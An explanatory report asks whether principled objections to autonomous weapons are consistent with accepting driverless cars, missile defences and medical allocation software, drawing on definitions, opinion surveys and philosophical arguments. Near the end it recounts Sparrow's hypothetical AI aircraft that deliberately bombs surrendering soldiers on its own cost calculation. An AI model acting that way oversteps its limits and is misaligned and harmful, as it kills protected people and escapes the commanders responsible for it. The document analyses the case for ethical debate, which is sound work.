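# Are objections to autonomous weapons consistent with accepting self-driving cars, missile defences and medical AI?

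## The four kinds of machine decision and how to test for consistency

Machines already take part in several kinds of life-and-death decision. Some weapons find and attack targets without an operator choosing each one. Driverless cars carry passengers through traffic, where a mistake can kill. Missile defences fire at incoming warheads faster than a crew could, and hospital software ranks patients for scarce treatments. People tend to judge the weapons more harshly than the rest. Someone may believe that a machine must never decide to kill a human being and still take a driverless taxi home, welcome the missile defence that covers their city, and accept a computer-ranked waiting list for livers. Yet any of these machines can determine who lives and who dies, so if the rule about killing is as general as it sounds, it seems to apply to the taxi as well.

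Whether there is a real conflict depends on what the person means by "decide to kill" and on the reason behind the rule. Here, a machine "decides" when its output settles what happens in a particular case without a person approving it first. The machine need not deliberate or understand anything. People always settle a good deal beforehand, though how much varies by machine.

### What each machine decides

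An *autonomous weapon* is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. This definition closely follows the US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the directive on autonomy in American weapons. The person who launches such a weapon usually decides where and for how long it may search, and for what kind of target. Its sensors and software then pick the particular truck, radar or soldier. In a *semi-autonomous* weapon, an operator makes that choice, as when a crew sends a homing missile after one tank. The operator may also choose a particular group, such as one formation of tanks, but under the directive a whole model of tank is too broad a choice to make the weapon semi-autonomous. The chair of the United Nations expert group on these weapons drew much the same line in September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. A system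 that itself picks targets from within a class can be autonomous even if a human chose the class.

Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes existing weapons of this kind. They include the Israeli Harpy, a drone that could find and destroy enemy radars on its own in the early 1990s, and the V2U, which Russia deployed in 2025 and which can reportedly choose and strike targets with no radio link to an operator. The American Altius drone can carry out a whole mission alone, but its maker's chief executive has said that an operator makes the final call on each strike. The UN chair said that the group's definition depends on what a system is capable of, so the Altius might well fall under it. How the drone is used matters more for the moral question, because the machine does not take the decision as long as an operator approves each strike.

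A *self-driving car* adjusts its speed, lane position and distance from others many times a second. Each adjustment shifts a little of the risk of death from some people to others, which makes it a *crash trade-off*. Giving a cyclist more room, for example, may bring the car closer to oncoming traffic. The software also makes a crash trade-off in the very rare emergency that leaves only bad options, when it determines who bears the worst harm. Engineers set the general pattern of these choices long in advance, within any limits set by regulators. They do this partly by writing rules and partly by training the software on examples of driving, and none of them needs to specify whom the car should hit.

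An *automated missile defence* can detect, select and shoot down incoming missiles, shells or aircraft without a human decision on each shot. A crew typically switches on the automatic mode, defines what counts as a threat, and supervises the system, and can stop the firing. Military writers call this having a human "on the loop". With a human "in the loop", a person must act before each shot, and with humans "out of the loop", nobody supervises. *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Dombrovszki, 2021) gives the Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that protects warships, as an example of a system with a human on the loop.

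Dombrovszki uses "autonomous weapon" only for machines with no human on the loop, whereas the Department of Defense also counts supervised ones. The draft definition in the *Rolling text* (2025) of the UN's GGE on LAWS is also broad, and can include a weapon that destroys only objects, though the draft leaves room to exclude some types of system later. Under the department's definition, a missile defence is an autonomous weapon, so anyone who objects to all autonomous weapons also objects to missile defences. To keep the cases separate, from here on "autonomous weapon" without further description means a weapon that attacks people.

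American policy also treats the two differently. Under the 2023 rules, senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before fielding. Supervised systems that target objects to defend bases and crewed ships from very fast or massed attacks need no such review. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update to the rules, so US senator Gallego (2026) asked the defence secretary how the department would limit the risks of a hasty revision.

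*Allocation of care* means deciding which patients receive a treatment that not everyone can have, such as a donor organ or an intensive-care bed. Software usually does this by computing a score for each patient and sorting the list. Priority for a donor liver, for instance, can depend on a score calculated from blood tests. Committees of doctors and officials choose the formula's inputs and their weights, and the medical team can generally override the result. The machine makes more of the decision when it has learned the weights from past cases, or when busy staff approve its ranking without checking it.

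### Distinctions that the arguments rely on

An *in-principle objection* would remain even if the machine performed better than any human. An example is "No machine should take a life, however accurate it is." A *contingent objection* rests on facts that could change, such as error rates or weak oversight. "This drone cannot tell a farmer with a spade from a fighter with a rifle" is contingent, because a better drone might be able to.

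Campaigns and official statements often mix in-principle objections with contingent ones. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation with a special role in the law of war, wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) ends with a call for warfare "governed by humans, not machines", which sounds like an in-principle demand. But its specific reasons for the ban are largely contingent. The ICRC finds it hard to picture realistic combat in which such weapons would not put civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers at serious risk of unlawful attack, and it fears that the weapons would spread to police forces and armed groups.

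The *doctrine of double effect* is the view that intending a death, as an end or as a means, is harder to justify than causing it as a foreseen side effect. The usual example compares two bomber pilots. One bombs a weapons factory, knowing that some people living nearby will die. The other bombs those people to frighten the enemy into surrender. On this view, the second pilot does something worse, even if both kill the same number of residents.

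The distinction between *doing and allowing* separates causing a harm from failing to prevent it. Someone who pushes a stranger into a river does harm, while someone who walks past a stranger already drowning allows it. Most people think the push is worse, though they don't think walking past is fine. This distinction is independent of the one drawn by double effect, since a passer-by who refuses to help because they want the stranger dead both allows the death and intends it.

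*Liability to be killed* means having lost, through one's own conduct or role, the right not to be killed in a given situation. If a man is about to murder someone and only a shot will stop him, shooting him does not wrong him. If he surrenders, he regains that right. In war, the law lets soldiers attack enemy soldiers at nearly any time, but not those who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. Philosophers disagree about whether every enemy soldier has also lost the *moral* right not to be killed, especially when the soldier is defending a country against an aggressor.

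### The test

Take someone who objects to autonomous weapons on some principle. The test is to see whether that principle, as the person states it, also applies to a machine that the person accepts. If it does, the person has to do one of three things:

- reject the other machine too;
- drop the principle, and either find a different objection to the weapons or stop objecting;
- name a morally relevant difference between the machines, and rewrite the principle to include it.

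A *parity argument* holds that an objection to one technology applies equally to another that the objector accepts.

The original principle has the form "any machine with feature F is wrong", and both the weapon and the taxi have F. The revised principle has the form "any machine with both F and G is wrong", where the weapon has G and the taxi doesn't. Finding some G is easy, since no two machines are alike, so G must matter morally for a reason other than exempting the taxi. The person must also be willing to accept the new principle everywhere else it applies.

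The ICRC proposes banning autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons" and restricting others to targets that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks, radars and warships. This would allow missile defences. But tanks and warships have crews, so anyone who treats this as a rule about killing must explain why a machine may sink a ship with its sailors aboard but may not shoot one of them on the quay. The ICRC's reasoning supplies an answer based on the risk of mistakes. A warship stays a warship, whereas a soldier may be trying to surrender and a bus that carried troops yesterday may carry civilians today. This answer is sensible, but it would weaken if machines became good at recognising surrender.

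When we apply the test to the person in the driverless taxi, we first have to settle what "a machine must never decide to kill" means. It may mean that a machine must never make a choice that settles who dies. That rule applies to the taxi in an emergency, and arguably to the liver list, so a passenger who accepts it would have difficulty justifying the ride. Or it may mean only that a machine must never target a human being, which the taxi doesn't do, so the passenger can accept that rule and still ride consistently.

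Two well-known objections to autonomous weapons are broad in this way. One points to a *responsibility gap*, a harm caused by a machine for which no person can fairly be held responsible. The other, the *right-reasons argument*, is that life-and-death decisions must be made for moral reasons, and machines cannot act for such reasons. Neither is specific to weapons, so both seem to apply at least to cars. The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser, who put forward a version of the right-reasons argument, try to identify a difference that exempts cars. But in a passage Dombrovszki quotes, they also accept that perhaps no autonomous system could meet the standard, and this does not seem to trouble them much.

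### Different verdicts and inconsistent ones

Someone who approves of one machine and condemns another is inconsistent only if they hold a principle that applies to both. Contingent objections can produce different verdicts without inconsistency. For example, someone who opposes any machine that kills more innocent people than the humans it replaces can accept cars, reject weapons, and revise either verdict when the figures change.

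A principle may also count against something without ruling it out. Someone might hold that leaving a life-and-death decision to a machine is always regrettable, but that the lives saved by safer driving outweigh the regret. This position is consistent, but it rules out an absolute objection to autonomous weapons, because a weapon that saved enough lives would be acceptable for the same reason.

Someone who fails the test has made a mistake, but the test doesn't show where. If weapons and cars do not differ in any way that matters, the hostility to weapons might be prejudice, or the welcome for cars might be complacency. Dombrovszki accuses critics of autonomous weapons of a double standard but leaves this choice open, arguing that without a relevant difference, people should either welcome the weapons along with other potentially lethal AI or rule out all of it. Both verdicts may even be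 right and only the stated principle wrong, if people sense a real difference between the two cases but explain it badly. Passing the test proves little either, because someone who would happily let machines kill in every field would also pass.

### The four machines compared

Most proposals for a morally relevant difference draw on one of six features. An asterisk marks an answer that people dispute.

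| Feature | Autonomous weapon | Self-driving car | Missile defence | Allocation of care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does anyone aim at a death? | Yes* | No* | No, if the target has no crew; for crewed aircraft, yes* | No |
| Is the victim liable to be killed? | Enemy soldier: yes*; civilian: no | No | Aircrew: yes*; people under falling debris: no | No |
| Does the victim consent or benefit? | No* | Passenger: yes; pedestrian: may benefit* | People under falling debris: may benefit* | Patients may benefit from the system as a whole* |
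| Doing or allowing? | Doing | Doing* | Doing, if debris or a shot kills; allowing, if a missile gets through | Allowing* |
| Is the target a person or an object? | Person | No target | Object; crewed aircraft* | No target |
| Is there time for a human to decide? | Often* | Not in an emergency | Often not | Usually |

The disputes about aim arise partly because a machine has no intentions in the ordinary sense. If anyone aims at a death, it is the commander who launches the weapon, and the commander may never know of the particular soldier it kills. Some philosophers add that even a soldier with a rifle aims only to stop the enemy and would be content to capture them. With cars, a rule written in advance to steer towards one person and away from five can look more like choosing a victim than like an accident, even though nobody wants anyone dead.

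Consent is disputed because almost nobody asks pedestrians whether they accept driverless cars. Pedestrians may still gain if the cars lower their *ex ante risk*, which is each person's chance of being harmed, judged before anyone knows who the victims will be. It is an open question whether such a gain can substitute for consent, and the same question arises for people who live where missile debris lands and for patients whom a formula regularly ranks near the bottom. Defenders of autonomous weapons can claim a similar gain for civilians in a war zone if the machines make fewer mistakes than soldiers do.

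The distinction between doing and allowing harm is hard to apply to cases of staying on course or taking something away. A car that stays in its lane and hits someone has plainly struck that person, yet some would say that by not swerving it merely let the collision happen. Giving a hospital's last ventilator to one patient allows another to die. Many people see removing it from a patient who is already using it as doing harm, while others see no moral difference between the two.

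Time is the feature that most clearly favours missile defence. The US exemption covers "time-critical or saturation attacks", and in a saturation attack more missiles arrive at once than a crew could handle. An attack on soldiers is seldom so urgent, since the attacker usually picks the moment. The problem there is more often jamming, which can cut the radio link to a drone such as the V2U, so an operator might have plenty of time to decide but no way to send the decision. A car emergency leaves no time to decide, but the engineers had months to decide how the car would behave.

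## What people say about machines deciding in war, on the road and in hospital

Opinion polls report what share of a population accepts each machine, but consistency depends on how one person's views fit together. Suppose that 60% of people reject autonomous weapons and 50% reject self-driving cars. The share who reject the weapons but accept the cars could then be anywhere from 10% to 50%. It is 10% if everyone who rejects the cars also rejects the weapons. It is 50% if the 40% who accept the weapons all reject the cars, because then only 10% reject both.

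To identify people whose views are inconsistent, a researcher has to ask the same person about both autonomous weapons and self-driving cars, and why they hold each view. Someone who rejects the weapons because of their error rate can accept the cars without contradiction. Surveys about how a machine should choose, such as the Moral Machine's questions about whom a self-driving car should hit or polls on which patient should get an organ, are less useful because their questions assume that the machine may choose at all.

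### The same decision by a human and by a machine

In *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018), the psychologists Bigman and Gray compared people's views of a machine and a human in the same role. For most of their experiments they recruited around 240 Americans and Canadians through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant read about either the human or the machine, then rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that it was appropriate for this decision-maker to decide, that it should be the one to decide, and that it should be forbidden from deciding. The three answers combine into a permissibility score, on which 5 is full approval.

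The driving question was abstract. Participants read that driving sometimes involves life-and-death decisions, and that either a human driver or a computer program would make them in a new car model. In the parole experiment, either a state committee or a supercomputer decided which prisoners to release. The other stories were more vivid. In one, a car has hit a boy, who will probably be paralysed unless he has an operation that carries a 5% risk of killing him. Nobody can reach his parents, so a doctor or a computer decides to operate. In another, a colonel or a computer fires a missile at a suspected terrorist in a crowded suburb of Baghdad. The missile misses him and kills four children on their way to school.

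| Decision | Machine | Human | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving (no outcome given) | 2.80 | 4.33 | 1.53 |
| Parole (no outcome given) | 1.80 | 3.42 | 1.62 |
| Surgery, the boy dies | 1.91 | 2.81 | 0.90 |
| Surgery, the boy recovers | 2.71 | 3.43 | 0.72 |
| Drone strike, four children die | 1.69 | 2.97 | 1.28 |
| Drone strike, successful and failed versions pooled | 1.90 | 3.53 | 1.63 |

People preferred the human in every field, including driving. The program's driving score of 2.80 was slightly below the midpoint of 3, so participants on average leaned against letting a car decide when the question mentioned life and death. This is a problem for the report's question, which assumes that people accept self-driving cars.

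Weapons look like a special case in the machine's own scores, which are lowest for the failed strike, but not in the gap between the human and machine scores. The colonel also scores much lower than the human driver, presumably because people dislike a strike that kills children whoever orders it. Using the gap removes some of that dislike, and the gap is larger for driving (1.53) than for the failed strike (1.28). On this measure, people objected to automating the car at least as much as to automating the missile.

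That ranking is unreliable. When Bigman and Gray repeated the missile-strike experiment with a new sample and added a version in which the missile kills the terrorist, the pooled gap rose to 1.63, slightly above the gap for driving. Different people answered each question, and the stories differ in much more than the field. For instance, the driving question has no victim, and only some of the stories described the computer as "totally lacking in emotional compassion". The experiments are good evidence that people rate machines lower in all four fields, but they don't reliably show where the gap is largest. Parole has one of the largest gaps even though nobody in that story dies, so people's dislike of machines making grave decisions isn't confined to killing.

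### Is the aversion about results?

People who object in principle to machines making these decisions should still object when the results are good. In the strike experiment, success raised the scores of both the colonel and the computer, and the gap between them did not change significantly. The gap also remained when the boy recovered. Bigman and Gray conclude that people don't object simply because they expect machines to do worse. This evidence is only partial, because one good result reveals little about reliability, just as a passenger who gets home safely with a drunk driver can still think the driver should not have been driving.

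Their test of expertise is more informative. They asked 201 people whether the doctor or the computer should decide on the boy's surgery. When both had a success rate of 75%, only 7% chose the computer. When the computer's rate was 95% and the doctor's still 75%, 72% chose the computer. So a large enough advantage overcame most people's objection to the medical machine. The other 28% chose the doctor, whose failure rate was five times as high. Some may object to the machine in principle, while others may not have believed the figures.

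The result changed when each person again judged only one decision-maker. A computer with a 95% success rate scored 2.63, and a doctor with a 75% rate scored 2.94, even though everyone had read that doctors succeed 75% of the time on average. Success rates made no significant difference to any decision-maker's score, including the doctor's. This should make us cautious about permissibility scores in general, because if they barely change with competence, even for human decision-makers, they can make an objection look more principled than it is.

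People are much happier with a machine that advises than with one that decides. Of 100 participants asked about the surgery decision, 64 chose the doctor with the computer's recommendation, 32 chose the doctor alone and 4 chose the computer. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) reviewed 251 studies in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* and also found more support for AI that adds to human abilities, as in medical diagnosis, and more scepticism where it seems to replace human judgement or threaten people's rights.

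People seem less reassured when a human can only veto a computer's decision. In *When Do People Want AI to Make Decisions?*, Kramer, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2018) asked each of about 300 participants whether humans or computers should make 18 kinds of decision, including the sentencing of criminals. Some participants read that a human could override the computer and others read that nobody could, but this made no significant difference to their answers in any of three samples. This suggests that people care more about having what military writers call a human "in the loop", who takes part in the decision, than one "on the loop", who supervises and can intervene. The comparison is rough because the two teams asked different questions, but it matters for missile defences, where the crew can often only supervise.

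### Minds

Bigman and Gray attribute part of the aversion to a belief that machines lack a full mind. They asked participants how far each decision-maker could think and plan (*agency*) and how far it could feel things such as pain and fear (*experience*). In the failed strike, the computer scored 2.63 for agency and the colonel 3.62. The gap was more than twice as large for experience, where the computer scored 1.16, almost the minimum, and the colonel 3.28.

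They then used mediation analysis, a statistical method, to estimate how much of the human's advantage would remain if people saw the same amount of mind in the human and the machine. No significant advantage remained for the failed strike or the fatal surgery, but some remained for parole. They did not ask about minds in the driving experiment, so the explanation is untested there.

A mediation analysis cannot establish which belief causes which. Someone who already dislikes the computer's role may rate its mind lower for that reason. To check, Bigman and Gray tried to change how much mind people perceived in the medical computer by giving it an expressive voice and having it describe its emotions. Participants credited it with a little more feeling than a flat-voiced version (1.95 against 1.14), but rated its role as hardly more permissible (2.43 against 2.29). Bigman and Gray suspect that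 a machine claiming to have feelings is also unsettling, which may have cancelled any gain.

Changing the description of the human had more effect. Participants rated the colonel 2.76 when they read that he had little capacity for feeling, and 3.24 when he had a great deal. They rated him 2.71 when he was poor at thinking, and 3.27 when he was good at it. So people do seem to care about the mind behind a decision, and they hold humans to the same standard.

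### The same Americans on cars, surgery and weapons

Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues (2023), in *Adopting AI*, come closer to what the overlap problem requires, because they put several fields to the same respondents. They used two surveys of 1,000 American adults, one from 2018 and one from 2020, with different people each year. Each respondent rated support for four developments from 1 to 4:

| Development | 2018 | 2020 |
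|---|---|---|
| Automated responses to cyber attacks | 2.57 | 2.36 |
| Surgery by autonomous systems | 2.48 | 2.37 |
| Self-driving vehicles | 2.35 | 2.41 |
| Weapons that target and fire with no human input after activation | 2.20 | 2.03 |

Weapons had the least support in both years. But the midpoint of this scale is 2.5, and by 2020 all four averages were below it. Respondents tended to oppose driverless cars too, though less strongly, and they were less willing to ride in one (2.19) than to support the technology. Driverless cars have become much more common since then, so these figures are a poor guide to what people think of them today.

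The averages don't show how many people supported self-driving cars but opposed autonomous weapons. Horowitz and colleagues collected the answers needed to work this out, but they don't report that number or how closely each person's answers matched across fields. They promised to release the data, so someone could still do both calculations. They also asked about using AI to allocate scarce healthcare, but the paper gives no results for that question.

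Comparing who supports which machines gives indirect evidence about whether a single attitude lies behind all the answers. People with high familiarity with AI, measured by experience and knowledge, were between 6% and 10% more favourable to its use in vehicles, surgery and cyber defence than people with low familiarity. There was no such effect for weapons. If anything, respondents who did better on two factual questions about AI supported the weapons less. Republicans were more favourable than Democrats to autonomous weapons but less favourable to autonomous vehicles. A general view about machines therefore cannot fully explain the answers.

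Familiarity seems to explain part of the support for self-driving cars. Respondents who had used ride-hailing apps such as Uber before the pandemic were much more favourable to these cars. The paper's explanation is that they had already got used to handing over the driving. But the appendix shows that they were also more favourable to autonomous weapons, and using Uber does little to prepare someone for delegating decisions in war. A general openness to new technology probably explains some of both results.

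Support for the weapons also depended on the circumstances. In 2020 it was 2.03 for developing them but 2.31 for using them in a mission highly important to national security. The two questions were worded differently, so the size of the increase is uncertain. But someone who objected absolutely would oppose using the weapons even in important missions.

### What people mean by "never"

The most direct evidence on principles comes from *Beyond Killer Robots*, by Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026). In early 2026 they surveyed 9,000 people, 1,000 in each of nine countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, France, Spain, Italy, Finland, China and Taiwan. They asked each respondent to judge particular military uses of AI and to say whether they agreed with general principles, so their data can show whether the two go together. They did not ask about cars or hospitals.

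The uses differ in whether they involve lethal force and in how much people leave to the machine.

| | AI supports planning | AI advises during operations | AI acts by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-lethal | Finds supply routes in satellite images | Recommends safe evacuation routes | Controls drones that disrupt enemy communications |
| Lethal | Identifies possible targets for future air strikes | Suggests attack options during combat | Detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention |

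Respondents rated each use from 1, "not at all appropriate", to 7, "completely appropriate". The last use in the grid got the lowest rating in all nine countries, but only the British average, at 3.89, was below the scale's midpoint of 4 (the paper gives the midpoint as 3.5). The American average was 4.31, the German 4.15 and the Taiwanese 5.06.

The statements of principle drew much stronger reactions. One was that machines should "never" make life-and-death decisions unless a human is in control. The others were that "autonomous weapons violate fundamental ethical norms" and that using lethal ones is "morally unacceptable". Average agreement with the first ranged from 5.49 in China to 6.17 in Germany, again out of 7, and in every country it was higher than agreement with either statement about weapons. The first statement is also the hardest of the three to reconcile with riding in a driverless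 taxi, because it applies to all machines, not just weapons.

They do not seem to apply it very strictly, even to weapons. On average, Americans gave the "never" statement 6.05 and the machine that destroys enemy units by itself 4.31, though averages do not show how many individuals gave both answers. Jungherr and colleagues also combined the three statements into one measure of principled opposition and compared it with each person's ratings, allowing for their other attitudes and background. Respondents who were one standard deviation more opposed, a substantial difference, rated the autonomous lethal system only 0.17 points lower. Believing that AI benefits society went with a rating 0.74 points higher. Across all six uses, principled opposition made almost no difference (0.02 points).

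This may be plain inconsistency, with people agreeing to a moral rule and then ignoring it, but there are more charitable readings. The question describes a lethal defence system, and the researchers expect that an attacking weapon would have shown a stronger link. Respondents might also take "enemy units" to mean tanks more than people. And they may think that officers who switch a system on and set its limits keep "human control" over it, even if nobody intervenes afterwards. As with "decide to kill", much depends on how respondents understand the phrase.

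The survey method may also weaken the link. Some people agree with most survey statements, which would raise both their principled opposition and their approval of the weapon. People who opposed lethal autonomy more strongly were also more likely to give no rating for any of the six uses. In France, about a third of respondents did not rate the autonomous lethal system. The averages may therefore make the public look more accepting than it is.

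In *Morally opposed?*, Horowitz and Maxey (2026) classify attitudes to autonomous weapons by whether people hold them as moral convictions and whether they concern what the weapons inherently are or what the weapons are likely to do. They find that moral conviction is common, but that some attitudes depend on outcomes, especially the protection of civilians. Strong moral feeling is therefore weak evidence that someone objects in principle. Someone who passionately opposes a weapon because it kills too many children would have to reconsider if it killed fewer than soldiers do.

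Similar evidence comes from an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, described in the Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*. Ondřej Rosendorf and three colleagues varied what respondents read about the risk of hitting the wrong target, and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. Respondents reacted to the information about risk in similar ways in all four countries, while the type of enemy had no significant effect. Someone who objected purely on principle would have no reason to react to the risk of mistakes, so at least some people's views must depend on that risk.

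None of this shows how many people object in principle. *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence* (Chan and Kurtis, 2026), an experiment registered in May 2026, is designed to count them. The plan is to ask about 1,500 American adults to compare human decisions with an AI alternative, either in weapons or in courts. The AI is at first no better than the humans, and its stated improvement rises in steps, up to 100% for those who keep refusing. People who refuse every improvement on every measure count as "never-switchers". Each participant also rates how acceptable autonomous AI is in ten fields, which would provide the same-person data needed to address the overlap problem. The registration contains no results. Some never-switchers might simply disbelieve the promised improvement, so the count would be an upper estimate.

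### What the intuitions are evidence of

Suppose most people do feel that an autonomous weapon is worse than a self-driving car, whatever principle they give for it. Philosophers often treat such a feeling as some evidence of a real moral difference. In a *debunking argument*, a critic tries to remove that evidence by tracing the feeling to a cause that has nothing to do with whether it is correct. For example, if a man distrusts lifts only because he once saw a horror film about one, his distrust is not evidence that lifts are dangerous.

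Horowitz and colleagues suggest that *The Terminator* and similar stories may help to explain the low support for autonomous weapons, though they did not test this. It is not clear that films would reduce support for weapons more than for other autonomous machines. HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, runs a spaceship, so that film ought to put people off self-driving vehicles at least as much as weapons. Even if films do influence opinion, they may do so by drawing attention to a real danger.

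There is more evidence for unfamiliarity. Kramer and colleagues noticed that participants tended to prefer computers for decisions they had already heard of computers making, such as how closely one vehicle follows another. To test whether exposure changes minds, they had participants read a short article about kidney exchanges, in which patients whose willing donors are unsuitable for them swap donors. Afterwards, participants' views on who should run such an exchange had moved towards computers by about half a point on a 5-point scale. Views also moved among people whose version of the article mentioned that computers could do the job without saying how well they do it or whether they already do.

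Critics of autonomous weapons may be reacting to novelty, but the effect of familiarity is at least as much of a problem for people who accept self-driving taxis. If mere exposure makes people comfortable with a machine, their comfort with cars and hospital software is weak evidence that those machines are acceptable. Jungherr and colleagues found a strong link between seeing benefits in AI and approving of an autonomous lethal system, which raises the same worry. Their questions about benefits covered matters such as economic growth and whether AI helps parties communicate with voters, which have little to do with whether a weapon can recognise a civilian. Debunking arguments of this kind can therefore explain away approval as easily as disapproval, and they don't establish which of the two to give up.

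General fear of AI also explains the opposition poorly, because the people who saw the greatest risks in AI were slightly more favourable to the autonomous lethal system. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some respondents may want their own country to have a dangerous technology because they expect its rivals to have it. The result could also come from some respondents' tendency to agree with everything.

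The remaining debunking explanation is that people object to machines because they seem to lack minds. On this view, people judge a machine by how much it resembles a person, when they should judge it by how well it decides. But having a mind may be what matters, as the right-reasons argument holds, and people who rate an unfeeling colonel lower appear to share a similar view. They are applying the same standard to humans and machines, which is hard to dismiss as prejudice against machines.

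But this reply does not help someone who objects only to weapons. Bigman and Gray found that people saw almost no capacity for feeling in the computer in any of its roles. Its score was 1.20 in the parole experiment, 1.12 in the fatal surgery and 1.16 in the failed strike. If lacking a mind makes a machine unfit to decide, it is unfit in all three. Anyone who objects on this ground has to refuse machines in every field or explain why a mind matters more when someone is aiming to kill.

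The best evidence that people treat lethal force as special comes from the grid of military uses. Among Americans, moving from a system that advises to one that acts by itself lowered approval by 0.52 points for lethal uses but only 0.16 for non-lethal ones. The overall results show the same pattern. But the non-lethal example of a system acting by itself is jamming enemy communications, where much less is at stake for any individual. The same pattern would be expected if people objected to any machine deciding who lives or dies, in war or elsewhere. Distinguishing that view from a special objection to weapons would require a comparison with self-driving cars or medical AI.

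Autonomous weapons may also get the lowest rating simply because two dislikes add up, one of killing and the other of machines making grave decisions. Neither Horowitz and colleagues nor Jungherr and colleagues asked people to rate human soldiers doing the same job, so their results cannot rule this out. Bigman and Gray did include humans for comparison, and the extra penalty for machines was not reliably larger in war than on the road. If that result held when the same people judged both fields, the part of their objection to autonomous weapons that concerns machines would also apply to self-driving cars, and they would need some other reason, such as the lives saved, to ride in one.

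## The case that objecting only to weapons is a double standard

Surveys can show that people judge autonomous weapons more harshly than self-driving cars, but not whether they have good reason to. Dombrovszki looks for such a reason in the work of philosophers and finds hardly any. He takes the standard objections to autonomous weapons one at a time and concludes that self-driving cars, or other technologies that people accept, usually have the same faults. Yet philosophers tend to treat these faults as grounds for banning the weapons, but treat the same faults in cars as problems for engineers and lawyers to solve.

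The charge of a double standard has some force because societies already give grave decisions to agents whom nobody directly controls. MacIntosh (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality*, argues that sending a robot into battle is ethically not much different from sending a soldier there, or a police officer on patrol, or a lawyer into a trial. All of them make mistakes, and we keep the police even though officers sometimes arrest the wrong person. MacIntosh infers that machines may take over such roles if they do the job at least as well as humans. Someone who accepts that reasoning when machines replace taxi drivers has to explain why it fails when they replace soldiers.

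### Malfunction and hacking

Any machine can break down, be hacked or be stolen, and Dombrovszki treats these dangers together because their consequences are similar. A faulty or hacked car can kill people, and a faulty diagnostic system can harm patients, but few people want to stop developing either. Some critics reply that a weapon can do more damage. He answers that a car can drive into a crowd, and that planners want to connect cars to the networks that run cities, which would make new kinds of attack possible. He suggests that weapons might be the safer machines, since armies would use them only in militarised zones, where a fault would probably harm only combatants.

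That last suggestion is weak. Armies fight in cities, and Dombrovszki's own later example of a weapon's mistake is the destruction of a village full of civilians. The rest of the comparison is stronger. Thousands of cars can run the same software, so a single bad update could endanger people in many places at once. A critic can still say that the risk is worth taking for cars and not for weapons, but then the disagreement is about benefits. Dombrovszki thinks critics overlook the benefits of the weapons, including fewer dead soldiers.

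### Telling combatants from civilians

In 2012 Human Rights Watch argued that autonomous weapons would be unable to distinguish civilians from combatants. The hard cases include soldiers who are surrendering, guerrillas without uniforms, and civilians who have joined the fighting. Dombrovszki replies that driving through a city is no easier. A self-driving car has to understand a police officer's hand signals, anticipate drivers who break the rules, and cope with pedestrians who appear where they shouldn't. Philosophers nevertheless expect these cars to drive better than humans. He sees no reason to be more pessimistic about weapons, which could use aids such as transponders and limits on where and when they may attack. But he admits that this is speculation, and that only experience can show whether either machine makes people safer.

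An obvious difference is that enemies try to deceive a weapon. A soldier wears camouflage and has every reason to find out how the weapon's software identifies targets, whereas most people on the road want to be seen, which is why a cyclist wears a bright jacket. In a footnote, Dombrovszki grants that deception is normal in battle but says that everyone has an interest in a clear line between combatants and civilians. That may be true of both armies in the long run, but it is not true of a guerrilla who stays alive by looking like a farmer.

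Deception also makes trials less informative about how a weapon will perform in war. An enemy who discovers a trick that fools the weapon will use it again the next day, whereas a car company can count crashes over millions of miles and expect next year's roads to resemble this year's.

Someone can therefore accept the car and reject the weapon on this ground without a double standard. They might hold that no machine may use potentially lethal force unless it can reliably tell whom it may harm, and the weapon is less likely to meet that condition because the enemy tries to deceive it. But this objection depends on circumstances, and guerrillas fool human soldiers too. The objection is also weaker where disguise is difficult. A radar, for example, has to transmit to work, so it is hard to disguise as a civilian building.

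The law of war also forbids attacks that would do excessive harm to civilians compared with the military gain. Dombrovszki calls this a computational task, at which machines are better than people. A machine might well predict more accurately how many people a bomb will kill, but somebody has to decide how many deaths destroying a bridge would justify, because calculation cannot settle that. Weapons are like cars in this respect, though for a different reason from the one he gives, because somebody also has to decide how much a car should slow down to reduce a small risk.

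### Who is to blame

Dombrovszki thinks the responsibility gap is perhaps the hardest problem for autonomous machines, and the history of the idea supports his view that it isn't specific to weapons. Matthias introduced the idea in 2004 in *The responsibility gap*, with examples that included a lift, a robot pet and a medical program. He starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. With an ordinary machine, the maker hands control to the user through the operating instructions, or through common knowledge of how the machine works. We therefore blame the person who lit a candle if it burns a house down in normal use, but the manufacturer if it explodes.

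Machines that learn don't fit this pattern, because neither the maker nor the user can fully predict what they will do. A neural network stores what it has learned across a large set of numerical weights, so nobody can read through its rules and correct a bad one. Some machines also keep learning by trial and error after they enter service, which means they will make mistakes while in use.

The medical program checks biopsy images for lung cancer and is meant for poor rural areas that have no experienced pathologist. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, but this led to more false alarms, which can cause patients great distress and expense. Matthias thinks it would be unjust to blame the programmers if the program misdiagnosed a healthy woman with cancer, because they chose the less dangerous kind of error and made the program's limits known. The clinic also can't have a specialist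 check every result, since the program is meant for places without one.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, turned the problem into an argument against autonomous weapons. He imagines an aircraft, controlled by sophisticated AI, that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human who did this would face a war crimes charge, but Sparrow finds nobody suitable to charge here:

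- The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets. And if it learns from experience, it can make choices that they neither predicted nor controlled, much as grown children do things for which we don't blame their parents.
- The commander accepted a risk by launching it, like an officer who orders artillery fire knowing that some shells will land off target. But the more the aircraft really chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to hold the commander responsible for the choice.
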